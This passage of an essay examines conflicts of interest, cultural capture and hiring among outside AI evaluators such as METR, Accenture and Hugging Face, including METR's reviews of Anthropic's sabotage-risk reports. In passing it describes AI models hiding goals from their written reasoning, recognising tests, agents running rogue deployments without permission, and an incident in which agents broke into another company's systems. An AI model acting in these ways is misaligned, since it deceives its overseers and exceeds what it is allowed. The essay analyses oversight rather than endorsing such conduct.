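These rules are fairly demanding and in some ways go further than METR's published donation rules, since they cover friendships. But they define a conflict as one between an employee's private interests and official duties. An employee has to disclose a $51 gift, while the public summary doesn't mention a stake of several billion dollars held by the donors' nonprofit. According to Bak-Coleman, AEF-1 has a similar gap because it allows an evaluator's donors to have undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

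A funder can't easily exclude its main donor from a grant decision, because the money comes from that donor. It could publish the donor's AI holdings next to each grant to an evaluator. It could also pay evaluators several years in advance, so that they have less to fear from publishing one harsh report, or let people with no stake in AI companies choose the recipients. Tallinn's fund partly does the last of these by using recommenders, but he decides how much weight each one gets and can change the final amounts.

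These rules may soon matter much more. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, an Associated Press story, reports that Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares and that its seven co-founders plan to give away 80% of their equity. If the pledge means 5% of the whole company, it was worth about $59 billion in late November, around 1,700 times what Tallinn's fund recommended in 2025. METR's rules would bar gifts from Anthropic and from the co-founders while they work there. They don't clearly rule out a grant from a new foundation that holds Anthropic shares but has its own board, and other evaluators may have no such rules.

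## Friendships, shared workplaces and shared beliefs

Testers and safety staff at AI companies often belong to the same social circles. Many met as students or in their first jobs, and they tend to agree that advanced AI could be catastrophic. An evaluator could refuse all money from people who own AI shares and still employ testers whose friends work at the companies. Some critics think this closeness makes evaluators lenient with the companies, while others think the shared beliefs make evaluators exaggerate the danger.

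### What cultural capture is

The legal scholar James Kwak used the idea of cultural capture to help explain why American financial regulators were so lenient with banks before the 2008 crisis. Bribery didn't explain it, and the hope of a job on Wall Street explained only part of it. Kwak argued that regulators also absorb an industry's views through identity, status and relationships. They are more likely to accept an argument from someone they see as one of their own, look up to or know socially.

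All of these could affect an AI tester. A tester who thinks of herself as a safety researcher may see a company's safety team as colleagues with a different employer. People on that team may have written the papers she learned from, and she may have dinner with one of them on Fridays. These ties would hardly matter in a test with a clear pass mark, but an embedded assessment often depends on whether she believes someone's explanation.

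Suppose four testers all write that company A's monitoring would probably catch a rogue AI agent. The first took a $50,000 bribe from A. The second attacked the monitoring for two weeks and kept getting caught, so good evidence persuaded her. The third honestly agrees with A, having decided years ago, without any contact with the company, that this kind of monitoring usually works. The fourth accepted the claim because an old friend runs A's monitoring team, though he would have asked a stranger for the logs. He would sincerely say that the evidence had persuaded him. If an evaluator's staff keep accepting claims this way, the evaluator has a problem of cultural capture.

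Cultural capture is therefore hard to prove, though easy to allege. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited the book that contains Kwak's essay, complained that people diagnose capture far too readily. By their standard, anyone alleging capture should first say what the public interest required, in terms that others can dispute. The accuser should then show that policy shifted away from the public interest and toward the industry's, and that the industry intended the shift and did enough to have plausibly caused it.

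Nobody appears to have met that standard for an AI evaluator. People disagree about what the public interest requires, and it isn't clear which way the evaluators are moving. METR's agreements for its *Frontier Risk Report* gave the companies no right to approve the public text, although some earlier agreements had given them that right. But METR acknowledged that it had set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions and had tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR said that its need for good working relationships had influenced how it ran the project. Each choice is defensible, but customers and legislators would want to compare the four companies' safeguards.

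Intent is the hardest part of capture to show. The AI safety community is older than Anthropic, and several of the company's founders had ties to it. When a tester and an Anthropic researcher agree about rogue AI, Anthropic may not have caused the agreement, because both may have read the same books and blogs ten years ago. Carpenter and Moss wouldn't call that capture. The agreement could still make a test worse, because a shared blind spot does the same damage whether or not Anthropic caused it.

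Research on capture in AI governance has so far relied mostly on expert opinion. A 2024 study by Kevin Wei and three colleagues combined interviews with 17 AI policy experts and a review of earlier work on capture. Experts brought up the industry's power to set the agenda in 15 of the interviews, its advocacy in 13, and cultural capture through status in 7. Their main worry was that industry influence would lead to no AI regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasized certain goals. These counts reflect what informed people find plausible, and they concern policymakers more than testers. Status could easily matter in testing too, because a company's researchers often know more about the model than anyone else involved.

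### A small community

The effective altruism and AI safety communities overlap heavily, especially in the San Francisco Bay Area and London. The Bay Area has OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, and London has Google DeepMind's headquarters, the UK institute and Apollo Research. Staff of evaluators, funders and AI companies have worked alongside each other at Constellation, a Berkeley research center that provides workspace for people from many AI safety organizations. Fellowships such as MATS train newcomers to AI safety research by pairing them with mentors for several months. Some mentors work at AI companies, so testers may assess a company that employs their first mentor.

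People in the community also live together. When Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017, it disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano lived in the same house as Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy. Amodei and Christiano were then OpenAI researchers who also advised Open Philanthropy, and Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister. Seven years later, Amodei was running Anthropic and Christiano was head of AI safety at the US institute. A rule about current housemates would no longer have applied to them, but former housemates may trust each other for decades.

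METR has disclosed strong social ties to company staff, which could mean a marriage or a weekly game of football, and readers would weigh these very differently. Curi (2026) reported in the Axios article *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that he had joined after the investigation ended. The timing is relevant, but people usually discuss a board seat for some time before they take it, and the reply leaves open when those discussions began. Christiano's connection to OpenAI is also much older than the board seat.

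Employment records miss many of these ties. In a public exchange about METR's hiring, one longtime member of the community recognized about half of its staff as people who had been around AI safety for four to eight years. Hjalmar Wijk, for example, who later worked on the Hugging Face investigation, had been a summer fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organizations in the field. Others had done doctorates at the same Berkeley center or worked for the same funders. Barnes answered that only two or three had held full-time technical jobs in AI safety before METR hired them. Both accounts can be true, because someone can spend eight years in the community through a student group, a summer program and friends without ever holding a salaried job in it.

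A person who changes employers may keep close ties to the old one. Carlsmith announced his move in a post titled *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. He wrote that he was speaking only for himself but had shown the post to the communications staff of both organizations before publishing it, which is a normal courtesy among people who expect to keep dealing with each other.

In a 2024 paper, Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues studied how the AI safety community produces knowledge. They examined its online forums, career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research and prize competitions, and argued that these activities reinforce each other. For example, a student might find the forums, get advice there to work on AI risk, win a prize judged by community members, and then publish research that the next student reads. The paper has no comparison group and did not examine whether members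 test models differently from outsiders. Cancer researchers also train each other, give each other prizes and care deeply about their cause, but they can check their ideas against decades of patient records. AI testers have very little evidence of that kind so far.

Members of the community also often argue with each other. The career advice group 80,000 Hours has kept recommending jobs at Anthropic, while people on the Effective Altruism Forum have attacked the company for its commercial and military work.

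### How shared beliefs could affect a test

Beliefs affect which risks people test for. METR, for example, concentrates on the danger of losing control of AI. An evaluator is free to specialize, and readers who know its specialty won't mistake its report for a finding that a system is safe in general. But specialization becomes a problem if nearly every evaluator with inside access has the same specialty.

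Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, think the field is heading that way. Independent verification organizations are licensed outside bodies that would check whether AI systems meet set criteria. Kalkar and colleagues argue that current and proposed American laws mostly treat this job as checking frontier companies for catastrophic risk. In one of their examples, one user might have a model draft emails while another has it screen job applicants, and only the screening may need an independent evaluation. A tester who studies the model apart from its uses, to see whether it would try to escape, would learn little about whether it treats applicants fairly.

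Shared beliefs can also lower the amount of evidence a tester needs to feel reassured. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage. Anthropic had listed nine ways a model's sabotage could set up a catastrophe, such as poisoning the training data of later models. METR agreed that each of the nine added little risk and that ruling them out was enough to show the overall risk was low. But it disputed some important steps in the argument. It thought Opus 4 might be able to hide bad goals without ever stating them in its written reasoning, and might recognize tests without showing it. METR still considered the risk low, partly because the model's abilities were limited and partly because of experience with earlier models.

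METR may have been right, and it was willing to criticize, since an earlier draft of its review raised 23 issues. But Anthropic and METR argued in the same terms about the same nine scenarios. A career investigator of industrial accidents might have asked for a tenth, perhaps one based on what tired engineers approve late at night.

METR's review also says that METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much the effective computing power behind its models had grown. To check the company's written answers, METR wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal chat, but METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published the review. A few METR staff had also given informal comments on earlier drafts of the document METR reviewed. METR admitted that its practices would not have withstood a developer who was trying to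 game the review.

One episode in the review suggests that friendly reviewers can still ask awkward questions. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to hide what it is thinking. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

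The harder problem is that trusting someone makes some questions feel unnecessary, so nobody thinks to ask them. In one online debate about whether Anthropic's leaders would worry if their models seemed deceptive, a participant replied that they certainly would, citing personal conversations with them. That was only a forum discussion, but if a tester relied on such conversations in the same way, readers of the tester's report would have no way of knowing.

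Beliefs can also affect which critics testers listen to. A critic who says Anthropic is building models faster than it can learn to control them is joining an argument testers have had among themselves for years. Bak-Coleman, by contrast, dismisses claims that AI is about to destroy humanity as "crank", and a tester who chose this career to prevent such a disaster might stop reading there. That would be a mistake, because his complaints about who funds and staffs the evaluators don't depend on his opinion about extinction. People who find talk of extinction absurd can make the same mistake by ignoring METR's findings about gaps in a company's monitoring.

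### Too close, too alarmed, or both

Gyges's objection to METR's social ties is about particular people, who would have to step aside in ordinary auditing. Bak-Coleman makes a broader argument about the whole network. He expects defenders to reply that former company employees have sold their shares or changed their minds, and he answers that the structure matters more than anyone's intentions. He also cites METR's own policy, under which METR should imagine publishing the full details of a conflict and consider whether a reasonable outsider would then have materially less trust in the assessment. Bak-Coleman clearly thinks the outsider would.

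Curi reports that critics have singled out people at METR for their ties to effective altruism as well as to the companies. Critics who object to effective altruism here usually mean that the movement exaggerates the dangers of AI. At least one critic of these ties, Bak-Coleman, evidently also thinks AI doom is exaggerated. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, made a similar complaint about Anthropic in October 2025, when he accused it of using fear to influence regulation. According to Curi, some White House officials and AI executives also see the existing safety groups as too closely tied to the top AI companies. An executive would have reason to object to such ties if they suspected that an evaluator's friends mostly work for a rival.

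Evaluators could be both too close to a company and too alarmed about AI, because closeness mainly affects how they judge that company, while ideology mainly affects how dangerous they think AI is in general. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a company's model will attempt sabotage this year and a 50% chance that the safeguards will fail to stop it, so the risk of successful sabotage is 10%. A tester who is too gloomy about AI and too trusting of friends at the company might put those chances at 40% and 25%. Their overall estimate would still be 10%, which is right by luck, but their report would give the company reason to work on the model when the safeguards needed more attention. The report would also be good advertising for the company, because it would describe a powerful model with strong safeguards.

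METR's record doesn't fit this pattern very well. Its tester found serious flaws in Anthropic's monitoring in March 2026, and METR later judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risks of automated research. The *Frontier Risk Report* was also fairly measured about the danger, concluding that in February and March 2026 AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very robust. The Hugging Face incident in July makes this modest warning hard to dismiss as exaggeration, as a skeptic might have done in May, although the incident wasn't quite what METR had described and is little evidence about human extinction.

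The evaluators' replies deal better with money than with friendship. METR refuses company money, but that doesn't address its staff's social ties. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier companies are well suited to judge what models can do. This explains how the ties arose but doesn't show that they are harmless. As for ideology, METR states on its website that it worries about losing control of AI, and it describes its mission as publishing evidence. Readers can allow for a belief that an evaluator discloses, but this is much easier when they can also see the evidence.

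### Why beliefs are harder to manage than money

In November 2026, Kalkar and colleagues included a short section on political and ideological conflicts of interest. They think disclosure and recusal can manage financial conflicts, but that political and ideological ones are "harder to identify and contain". They propose no solution and call for research on when and why evaluators stop being impartial.

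Shared beliefs are harder to deal with than shares in a developer, which have a price and which a tester can sell. Disclosing a belief wouldn't help readers much, because they couldn't tell how it had affected the grading. Beliefs can also be correct. A tester who expects models to deceive their evaluators will design better tests if the models do that. Nobody would want a tester to give up a true belief in order to look neutral, but people disagree about which beliefs are true.

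Kalkar and colleagues have interests of their own, since two of them organize a project that tests how AI works in real-world use, the kind of evaluation they consider neglected. They may still be right, but their view that everyday harms deserve more attention is a judgment about priorities, as is METR's focus on losing control of AI.

Their proposals would take some decisions away from evaluators. Lawmakers would set the criteria for which systems need independent testing, and companies would pay into a fund without choosing who tests their systems. A panel of other evaluators could give a second opinion. This should stop a single community from deciding which risks count, though legislators have ideologies too. Evaluators would still judge whether a particular transcript is worrying, and their beliefs could affect that judgment.

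Evaluators from different backgrounds would help if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of three evaluators has a 20% chance of missing a serious flaw. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss it less than 1% of the time. If they learned from the same mentors and have exactly the same blind spot, the public will get three reassuring reports about the flawed system 20% of the time, which is as often as a single evaluator would miss the flaw.

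Some evidence suggests that outsiders notice different things. Eric Syphard, head of AI at the defense and technology contractor Booz Allen, told Curi that many evaluations don't measure how often models create software vulnerabilities or how much their answers vary with the prompt. Someone who has installed AI systems for clients might have these practical worries, which are unrelated to whether a model is scheming. Booz Allen is also paid to evaluate AI systems, so Syphard has a reason to find fault with existing tests. A more varied group of testers can also be less skilled, since a newcomer may miss a flaw that only a specialist would recognize.

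Other suggestions would make reviewers openly adversarial. Elon Musk proposed in September 2026 that American and Chinese AI companies review each other's models. Friendship probably wouldn't bias these reviews, but a rival would have good reason to exaggerate any flaw it found. Curi also reports that some people think the companies' rivalry makes the idea unlikely to happen. A milder version would assign one member of each team to argue against the draft conclusion, or pay a known skeptic to do it.

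Evidence is limited on how well people with opposed beliefs about AI can settle their differences. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger of AI to work through their disagreement over several weeks. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the skeptics put it at 0.12%. Neither group moved much toward the other. The institute also has links to the same community, and Bak-Coleman describes it as funded by effective altruism. The project's result suggests that adding a skeptic to a testing team won't produce agreement about the distant future. It might still produce agreement on narrower questions, such as whether a particular transcript shows an agent hiding what it did, because both sides can point to the same lines of text.

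Forensic science has a more modest technique, and Kalkar and colleagues cite some of the research behind it. Examiners record what they see in the crime scene material before they look at the suspect's sample, so that the sample can't influence how they read the evidence. AI testers could similarly grade transcripts with the company's name removed and record their judgments before hearing the company's explanation. Embedded testers would find this hard because they know which company they are assessing, so a colleague outside their team would have to do the grading.

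## Whether testing needs people trained inside AI companies

An evaluator could avoid many of these ties by never hiring anyone who has worked at an AI company. The usual objection is that the remaining candidates would miss too many dangers. Step by step, the argument is:

1. Good tests depend on skills such as elicitation, building the software that turns a model into an agent, and reading the records of a training run.
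2. People learn much of this only inside AI companies.
3. Few people have these skills.
4. Keeping those people out would cost more in missed dangers than it would save in bias.

If all four claims are true, evaluators should manage their ties to the companies instead of banning them.

A version of this argument came up in an online debate about a post claiming that outside evaluations of AI do more harm than good. One of its complaints was that evaluators aren't really independent of the companies. A reader replied that people also move between Wall Street and its regulators, which the reader thought made sense because regulators need to understand finance and few people do. The reader added that critics should point to bad decisions by evaluators instead of inferring harm from who knows whom. The post's author answered that people hide things and that bad decisions take time to document,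 so outsiders have to treat associations as evidence too. The author accepted that hiring a few senior people from industry can be good, but objected to the overall pattern.

The reader mostly discussed the benefits of the ties, which depend on how rare the expertise is and how long it takes to learn. Neither of them tried to answer those questions.

### How poor elicitation can hide a danger

Suppose an evaluator gives a model 50 hacking tasks, and the company has promised extra safeguards if the model can solve 40% of them. A hurried tester runs each task once with a plain prompt. The model solves nine, and the tester reports that it is well below the 40% threshold.

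A more patient tester reads the 41 failed transcripts. In some, the testing software had cut off long outputs, so the model never received the line it needed. In others, the model ran out of time while making progress, or refused to help. The tester fixes these problems one by one.

| Change to the test | Extra tasks solved | Total solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 9 of 50 (18%) |
| Show the model its full output | 8 | 17 of 50 (34%) |
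| Allow more time | 4 | 21 of 50 (42%) |
| Get round the refusals | 3 | 24 of 50 (48%) |

The model is the same throughout, but only the patient tester finds that it needs extra safeguards. A real attacker could keep trying, and allowing repeated attempts in the test could raise the score further. If a model solves a task one time in ten and the attempts are independent, it has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

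Testers can also overdo this. A tester who keeps adjusting the software on the same 50 tasks may end up with a setup that works only on those tasks. AISI therefore uses separate tasks for elicitation and for the final test.

In 2024, researchers at Princeton University tested GPT-4 Turbo on SWE-bench, a set of real bugs in public software. The model fixed 1.3% of them when it got some relevant files and had to write the fix in one go. It fixed 12.5% when the researchers gave it SWE-agent, a program that let it search the code, edit files and run tests. This is good evidence that elicitation matters a lot. It is also evidence that people can learn elicitation outside AI companies, because the researchers worked at a university and used a model that anyone could pay for.

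A test can understate a model's abilities because the testers have limited access to it, however skilled they are. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* quotes OpenAI's account of the early testing of GPT-4 by the Alignment Research Center, METR's former home. The center could not train the model further and never had the final version, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems.

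### What people without company careers have done

Biology is the clearest case where the important knowledge comes from outside AI companies. In 2025, SecureBio and its collaborators published the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about practical problems in virus laboratories. Expert virologists averaged about 22% on questions matched to their specialties, while OpenAI's o3 scored about 44% on the test. Writing such questions takes laboratory experience, so an engineer with five years at OpenAI could not have done it alone. AISI also has experts in each field write the marking schemes for its automated graders, which are calibrated against human experts' scores.

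The evidence from AISI is mixed. It started work in November 2023 and describes its evaluation team as one of the largest in the world. Its chief scientist and chief technology officer both came from AI companies, but there seem to be no public figures on how many of its other testers learned the work at the institute. AISI has released Inspect, the software it uses to write and run tests, so students can practice with it at home. One plausible reading is that a few experienced people from the companies can train many more who have never worked at one.

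METR's own hiring suggests that experience inside an AI company is not essential, since METR would presumably require it if it were. In a 2024 job advertisement, METR listed experience at a frontier lab as a bonus, alongside knowledge of subjects such as cybersecurity and fraud. In an early 2026 advertisement, *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, METR says it judges candidates mainly by work tests. Barnes has also said that only two or three of her staff had held full-time technical jobs in AI safety before joining, though some of the others may have done different work at AI companies.

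Established evaluators may have too little outside expertise in security. Ottenheimer (2026), in *METR DFIR Role*, mocked METR for advertising a job in cyberforensics (working out how a break-in happened) the same week it disclosed two security failures. Someone had stolen a key to METR's model access and spent roughly $600,000 in credits over three weeks before anyone noticed. A bug in a public website had also exposed unpublished evaluation data, and a stranger had to report it.

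Ottenheimer also points out that METR's first two visits to OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident relied on 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. METR's team asked for more and got it, but a forensic investigator would probably have made control over the evidence a condition from the start. Someone with ten years' experience investigating bank break-ins might have helped more than another former OpenAI researcher.

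### Skills and access

Some knowledge is hard to get outside the companies. Suppose a model's scores suddenly jump during a training run. The model may have learned to cheat the program that grades it, or the engineers may have changed the training data. Someone who has watched thirty large training runs would probably know what to check first. A student can learn the basics from open models such as OLMo, for which the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI has released data, code and training logs, but these models are much smaller than frontier models.

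The table sorts common testing work by what a newcomer would need.

| Work | What it requires | Where someone could learn it |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and marking biology questions | Laboratory experience | A university or a biology company |
| Getting the most out of an agent | Practice with models and agent software | Anywhere with paid access to good models |
| Attacking a company's monitoring | Security skills and knowledge of its systems | A security firm, then some weeks inside the company |
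| Judging whether a frontier training run looks normal | Having followed many such runs | Mostly inside an AI company |
| Knowing which employee to ask | Familiarity with the company | Inside that company |

Only the last two rows require long experience inside an AI company, and an embedded tester could get some of that experience without being an employee. For the other rows, outsiders often lack information that the company could give them. For example, a model may do better with tools that look like the ones it used in training. A former employee might know this already, but the company could also tell outside testers in a two-page note.

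METR's tester found the obscure flaw in Anthropic's monitoring in March 2026 with just three weeks of access, which weakens the case for hiring former Anthropic staff to do that kind of work. Apollo Research makes a stronger claim about access, arguing that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident because the behavior arose much earlier in development.

Embedded assessments weaken the claim that people can learn these skills only as company employees. If METR's six people stay at Anthropic for two years, they will have followed more frontier training than almost anyone who hasn't worked for an AI company. They could then use that experience to assess OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

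However, confidentiality limits what embedded testers can tell their colleagues, so each new tester may have to relearn much of what they learned. Embedded testers will also have learned much of what they know from Anthropic's engineers, perhaps including which oddities to ignore. Embedding can therefore replace the tie of past employment with a newer one that is just as close.

The first embedded testers also have to know what to ask for. A former employee probably helps most with this, since a company can answer every question truthfully and still not mention a log that nobody asked about. Once an evaluator has a good list of logs to request, it needs the former employee less.

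Having worked at an AI company doesn't settle the hardest questions either. In its autumn assessment of Anthropic, METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about it too. On questions like these, a former employee may be more confident than other testers but no more likely to be right.

### How scarce testers are

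Business Insider reported in August 2026 that METR was struggling to recruit. According to the account in 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), METR had 35 staff and was offering up to $503,000 a year. Barnes said METR could raise the money it needed and would ideally be many times larger, but couldn't find enough people. Neev Parikh, a researcher there, said the shortage already limited which questions METR could study, especially about how models reason internally.

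METR's advertised pay has risen quickly. Its 2024 advertisement offered research scientists $158,000 to $365,000, and the one from early 2026 offered $250,000 to $450,000, a 58% rise at the bottom of the range. The cyberforensics job that Ottenheimer criticized pays $402,048 to $578,583. The jobs aren't identical, but METR is clearly competing hard for people.

This is strong evidence that METR can't hire as many people as it wants at the standard it sets, but much weaker evidence that those people have to come from AI companies. For instance, high salaries for cyberforensics specialists suggest a shortage of people whom banks and security firms also want.

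Part of the problem may also be that qualified people don't want to leave their current jobs. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Business Insider that more AI company employees might join if there were a clear regulatory system, and that the field could then grow very fast. If Painter is right, a ban on company staff would exclude the people METR hopes to attract.

Some years earlier, METR said that the companies' reluctance to share access and information limited it more than its own capacity or expertise did. The companies have since offered far more access than a few dozen people can use, so the bottleneck is now capacity.

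New laws could widen the gap. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) describes a Massachusetts bill that would require a yearly audit of each company's compliance and an independent evaluation of catastrophic risk about every four months. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Irwin that "the AI universe is a very small one".

METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half people working for about eleven weeks. If five companies each needed three assessments of that size every year, the work would occupy roughly nine people full time. But that assessment covered only one question, how much AI was speeding up research. Covering four areas of risk in the same depth would take about 36 people, one more than METR's entire staff in August. The yearly audits would add to that.

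So the shortage is serious for an organization of 35, but the country would need only dozens or perhaps hundreds of new testers. Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that designs standards for AI audits, told Irwin that ongoing auditing is very demanding but that she doesn't expect it to be insurmountable. Representative Sara Jacobs is working on a bill to have the government do some of the testing while private auditors build up their staff.

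AI might eventually do some of this work, but it can't yet replace the people who design tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, presented METR's evaluations of public models on work relevant to AI research. One task was to design new AI evaluations, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's employees didn't consider any of them useful. METR's staff were judging attempts at their own work, and a specialist from another field might have been kinder, but harsh marking alone can't easily explain a complete failure.

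### How bank and nuclear regulators train people

American bank regulators also train many of their own examiners, an important point missing from the reader's comparison of AI evaluators to financial regulators. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, recruits many of its examiners straight from university. These recruits usually need around five years of courses and supervised work to earn a commission, which qualifies them to lead an examination.

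The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at every operating US nuclear power plant. New inspectors take courses, practice on simulators and accompany experienced colleagues before they qualify, which often takes more than a year. Many had already learned about reactors in the Navy.

Both examples suggest that an inspector doesn't need a career in the industry, but they also show how much time and support the training takes. An AI tester who spent five years qualifying would have started on models that nobody uses anymore. Bank examiners can work from manuals their predecessors wrote over decades, while AI testers are still inventing their methods.

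The Navy is perhaps the most useful part of the comparison because it runs its own reactors, so people can get years of practical experience without working for a power company. AI has no obvious equivalent, because governments don't generally build frontier models. A public institute could train its own smaller models, deliberately introduce faults into some training runs, and have new testers look for them. This would be expensive, and the models would still be smaller than frontier models, but it would teach people to read training records without first sending them to work at Anthropic.

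### Accenture and Hugging Face

Some evaluators are hiring from outside the AI developers. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Accenture's staff would test Anthropic's models and safeguards from inside the company. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to expand this kind of testing. Accenture's share would average at least $200 million a year, enough to pay 400 people $500,000 each if none of it went on computing or offices.

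Accenture can recruit and train people on a scale that METR can't. Faculty also has some experience training people, because its early business included a fellowship that prepared science PhDs for data science jobs. Accenture's staff are less likely than METR's to have old friends on Anthropic's safety team. They also know how ordinary businesses use AI, which could help them notice problems that researchers who worry about rogue agents overlook.

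It is less clear that they can judge whether a model is hiding its aims. Installing software at an insurance company doesn't obviously help with that, so Faculty may have to hire some of the same people METR wants. If it hires them from Anthropic or OpenAI, it loses much of its social distance from those companies.

Accenture's commercial ties to Anthropic are also much closer than METR's. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly, although it would prefer pooled or government funding. Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. When the two companies announced an earlier partnership, Anthropic described plans to give the tool to tens of thousands of Accenture's developers and to sell a joint service to other businesses. An Accenture tester who finds a serious flaw may therefore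 embarrass a company that is Accenture's supplier, customer and business partner.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, came out on the same day as the Accenture announcement. It asks companies to use evaluators that have deep technical expertise and no other significant commercial business with them. Accenture doesn't meet the second condition. The Forum's members include evaluators that may compete with Accenture, so they benefit from this rule, but the rule is sensible.

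Hugging Face has a different mix of strengths. Its staff clearly know how to test agents. *Evaluating agents on the Hub* (Rogge, 2026) describes running six open models through a long engineering benchmark and explains what broke. *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* (Ghosh, 2026) argues that evaluations are harder to scrutinize or build on when their methods, code and data stay private. Hugging Face has also published work on making benchmark results reproducible with the UK institute, in *How UK AISI and EvalEval Are Making Benchmark Results Reproducible* (Ghosh, 2026).

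This openness lets strangers check the tests, which would make up for a lot of bias. People can also learn from it how to build tests without getting a job at an AI company. But Rogge's six models were all open, and testing them is weak evidence of how well Hugging Face would do with a company's confidential training records or internal monitoring. An embedded assessment would also prevent Hugging Face from publishing much of what makes its work easy to check.

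Hugging Face isn't neutral either. OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July, so it has a grievance against OpenAI, and its business benefits when people choose open models over closed ones. The Stochastic Parrot's *What NVIDIA Is Buying* (2026) reports that Nvidia agreed in September to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion. Nvidia sells chips to the AI industry and has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, so the sale would give Hugging Face new financial ties to the companies it might test.

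### Missed dangers against bias

Even if former company staff are better testers, excluding them could still do more good than harm if bias leads them to play down enough of the flaws they find. Suppose company A's monitoring has a serious flaw. A former employee has an 80% chance of finding it, and an equally clever outsider has a 60% chance. If the former employee plays down one in ten of the flaws they find, the public still has a 72% chance of hearing about this one, compared with 60% if the outsider does the testing. The former employee would have to play down a quarter of their findings to lose the advantage.

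Suppose the task is to decide whether an ambiguous transcript is worrying. Company experience may help less here, so the chances might be 65% for the former employee and 60% for the outsider. The outsider would then be the better choice if bias hid more than about 8% of the former employee's findings. These numbers are guesses, but if they are roughly right, the case for using former employees is strong for technical attacks and fairly weak for overall judgments.

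An evaluator can also use both. If the former employee and the outsider search separately and their mistakes are unrelated, there is a 92% chance that at least one of them finds the flaw. The outsider could then write the conclusions, which would keep most of the former employee's knowledge while limiting their influence on the judgment. The outsider would still need enough skill to notice when a colleague's explanation doesn't make sense.

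A complete and permanent ban on former company staff looks hard to defend. It would have excluded Barnes, and without her there might be no METR. The argument from expertise justifies having some former staff on a team, particularly while the field is young, but it supports much less than its defenders sometimes want. It doesn't justify letting them hold shares in the company they're assessing, because selling the shares wouldn't make anyone worse at elicitation. Nor does it show that they should lead an assessment of a company they left nine months ago.

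Evaluators could also measure how much experience inside AI companies helps testers. A company could plant twenty flaws in a copy of its monitoring system and give two teams, one with former employees of AI companies and one without, three weeks to find them. Both teams would get the same documents and access to engineers. If the team without former employees found seventeen flaws and the other found eighteen, evaluators would have little reason to tolerate serious conflicts of interest for the sake of skill. If it found only six and the other found eighteen, critics would have to accept that excluding company staff makes testing much less effective.

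## What closely tied evaluators have published about the companies

If ties to the companies make testers lenient, the leniency should show somewhere in what they publish. METR is the best evaluator to check because it has judged Anthropic repeatedly. Between October 2025 and November 2026, it published five reviews of Anthropic's own reports on the risks of its models. It also assessed how much Anthropic's research was speeding up and wrote a report covering four companies.

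| Date | Subject | What METR had to work with | METR's main conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Unredacted report, written answers, one interview | Risk low, though Anthropic may be overconfident on some points |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report, answers to more than two dozen questions | Risk very low but not negligible; several supporting claims weak |
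| May 2026 | Automated research by Opus 4.6 or weaker models | Anthropic's report and some non-public material | Risk very low, but Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish it |
| May 2026 | Rogue AI agents inside four companies | The companies' most capable internal models, non-public information | Small rogue deployments plausible, highly robust ones not |
| October 2026 | Misalignment in Anthropic's models | Anthropic's internal report only | Risk low, with doubts about Anthropic's method |
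| November 2026 | Speed of Anthropic's research | Internal data, about fifteen interviews | Models improving about twice as fast as before |
| November 2026 | Automated research by Anthropic's models of July 15 | Private version of Anthropic's report, same internal data | Risk low, but an early warning threshold plausibly crossed |

In all five reviews, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, and in all five it disputed part of Anthropic's case.

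Anthropic's power over the text changed over time. In 2025 it read METR's review before publication under a nondisclosure agreement and changed nothing. METR had an informal understanding that Anthropic was checking for leaks, not approving conclusions. By March 2026 Anthropic could redact passages or veto the whole review. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) records one change, a minor point that METR reworded to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained Opus 4.6. Anthropic still had a veto in October. In November it had a right to redact, which it used heavily.

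### Low risk, weak arguments

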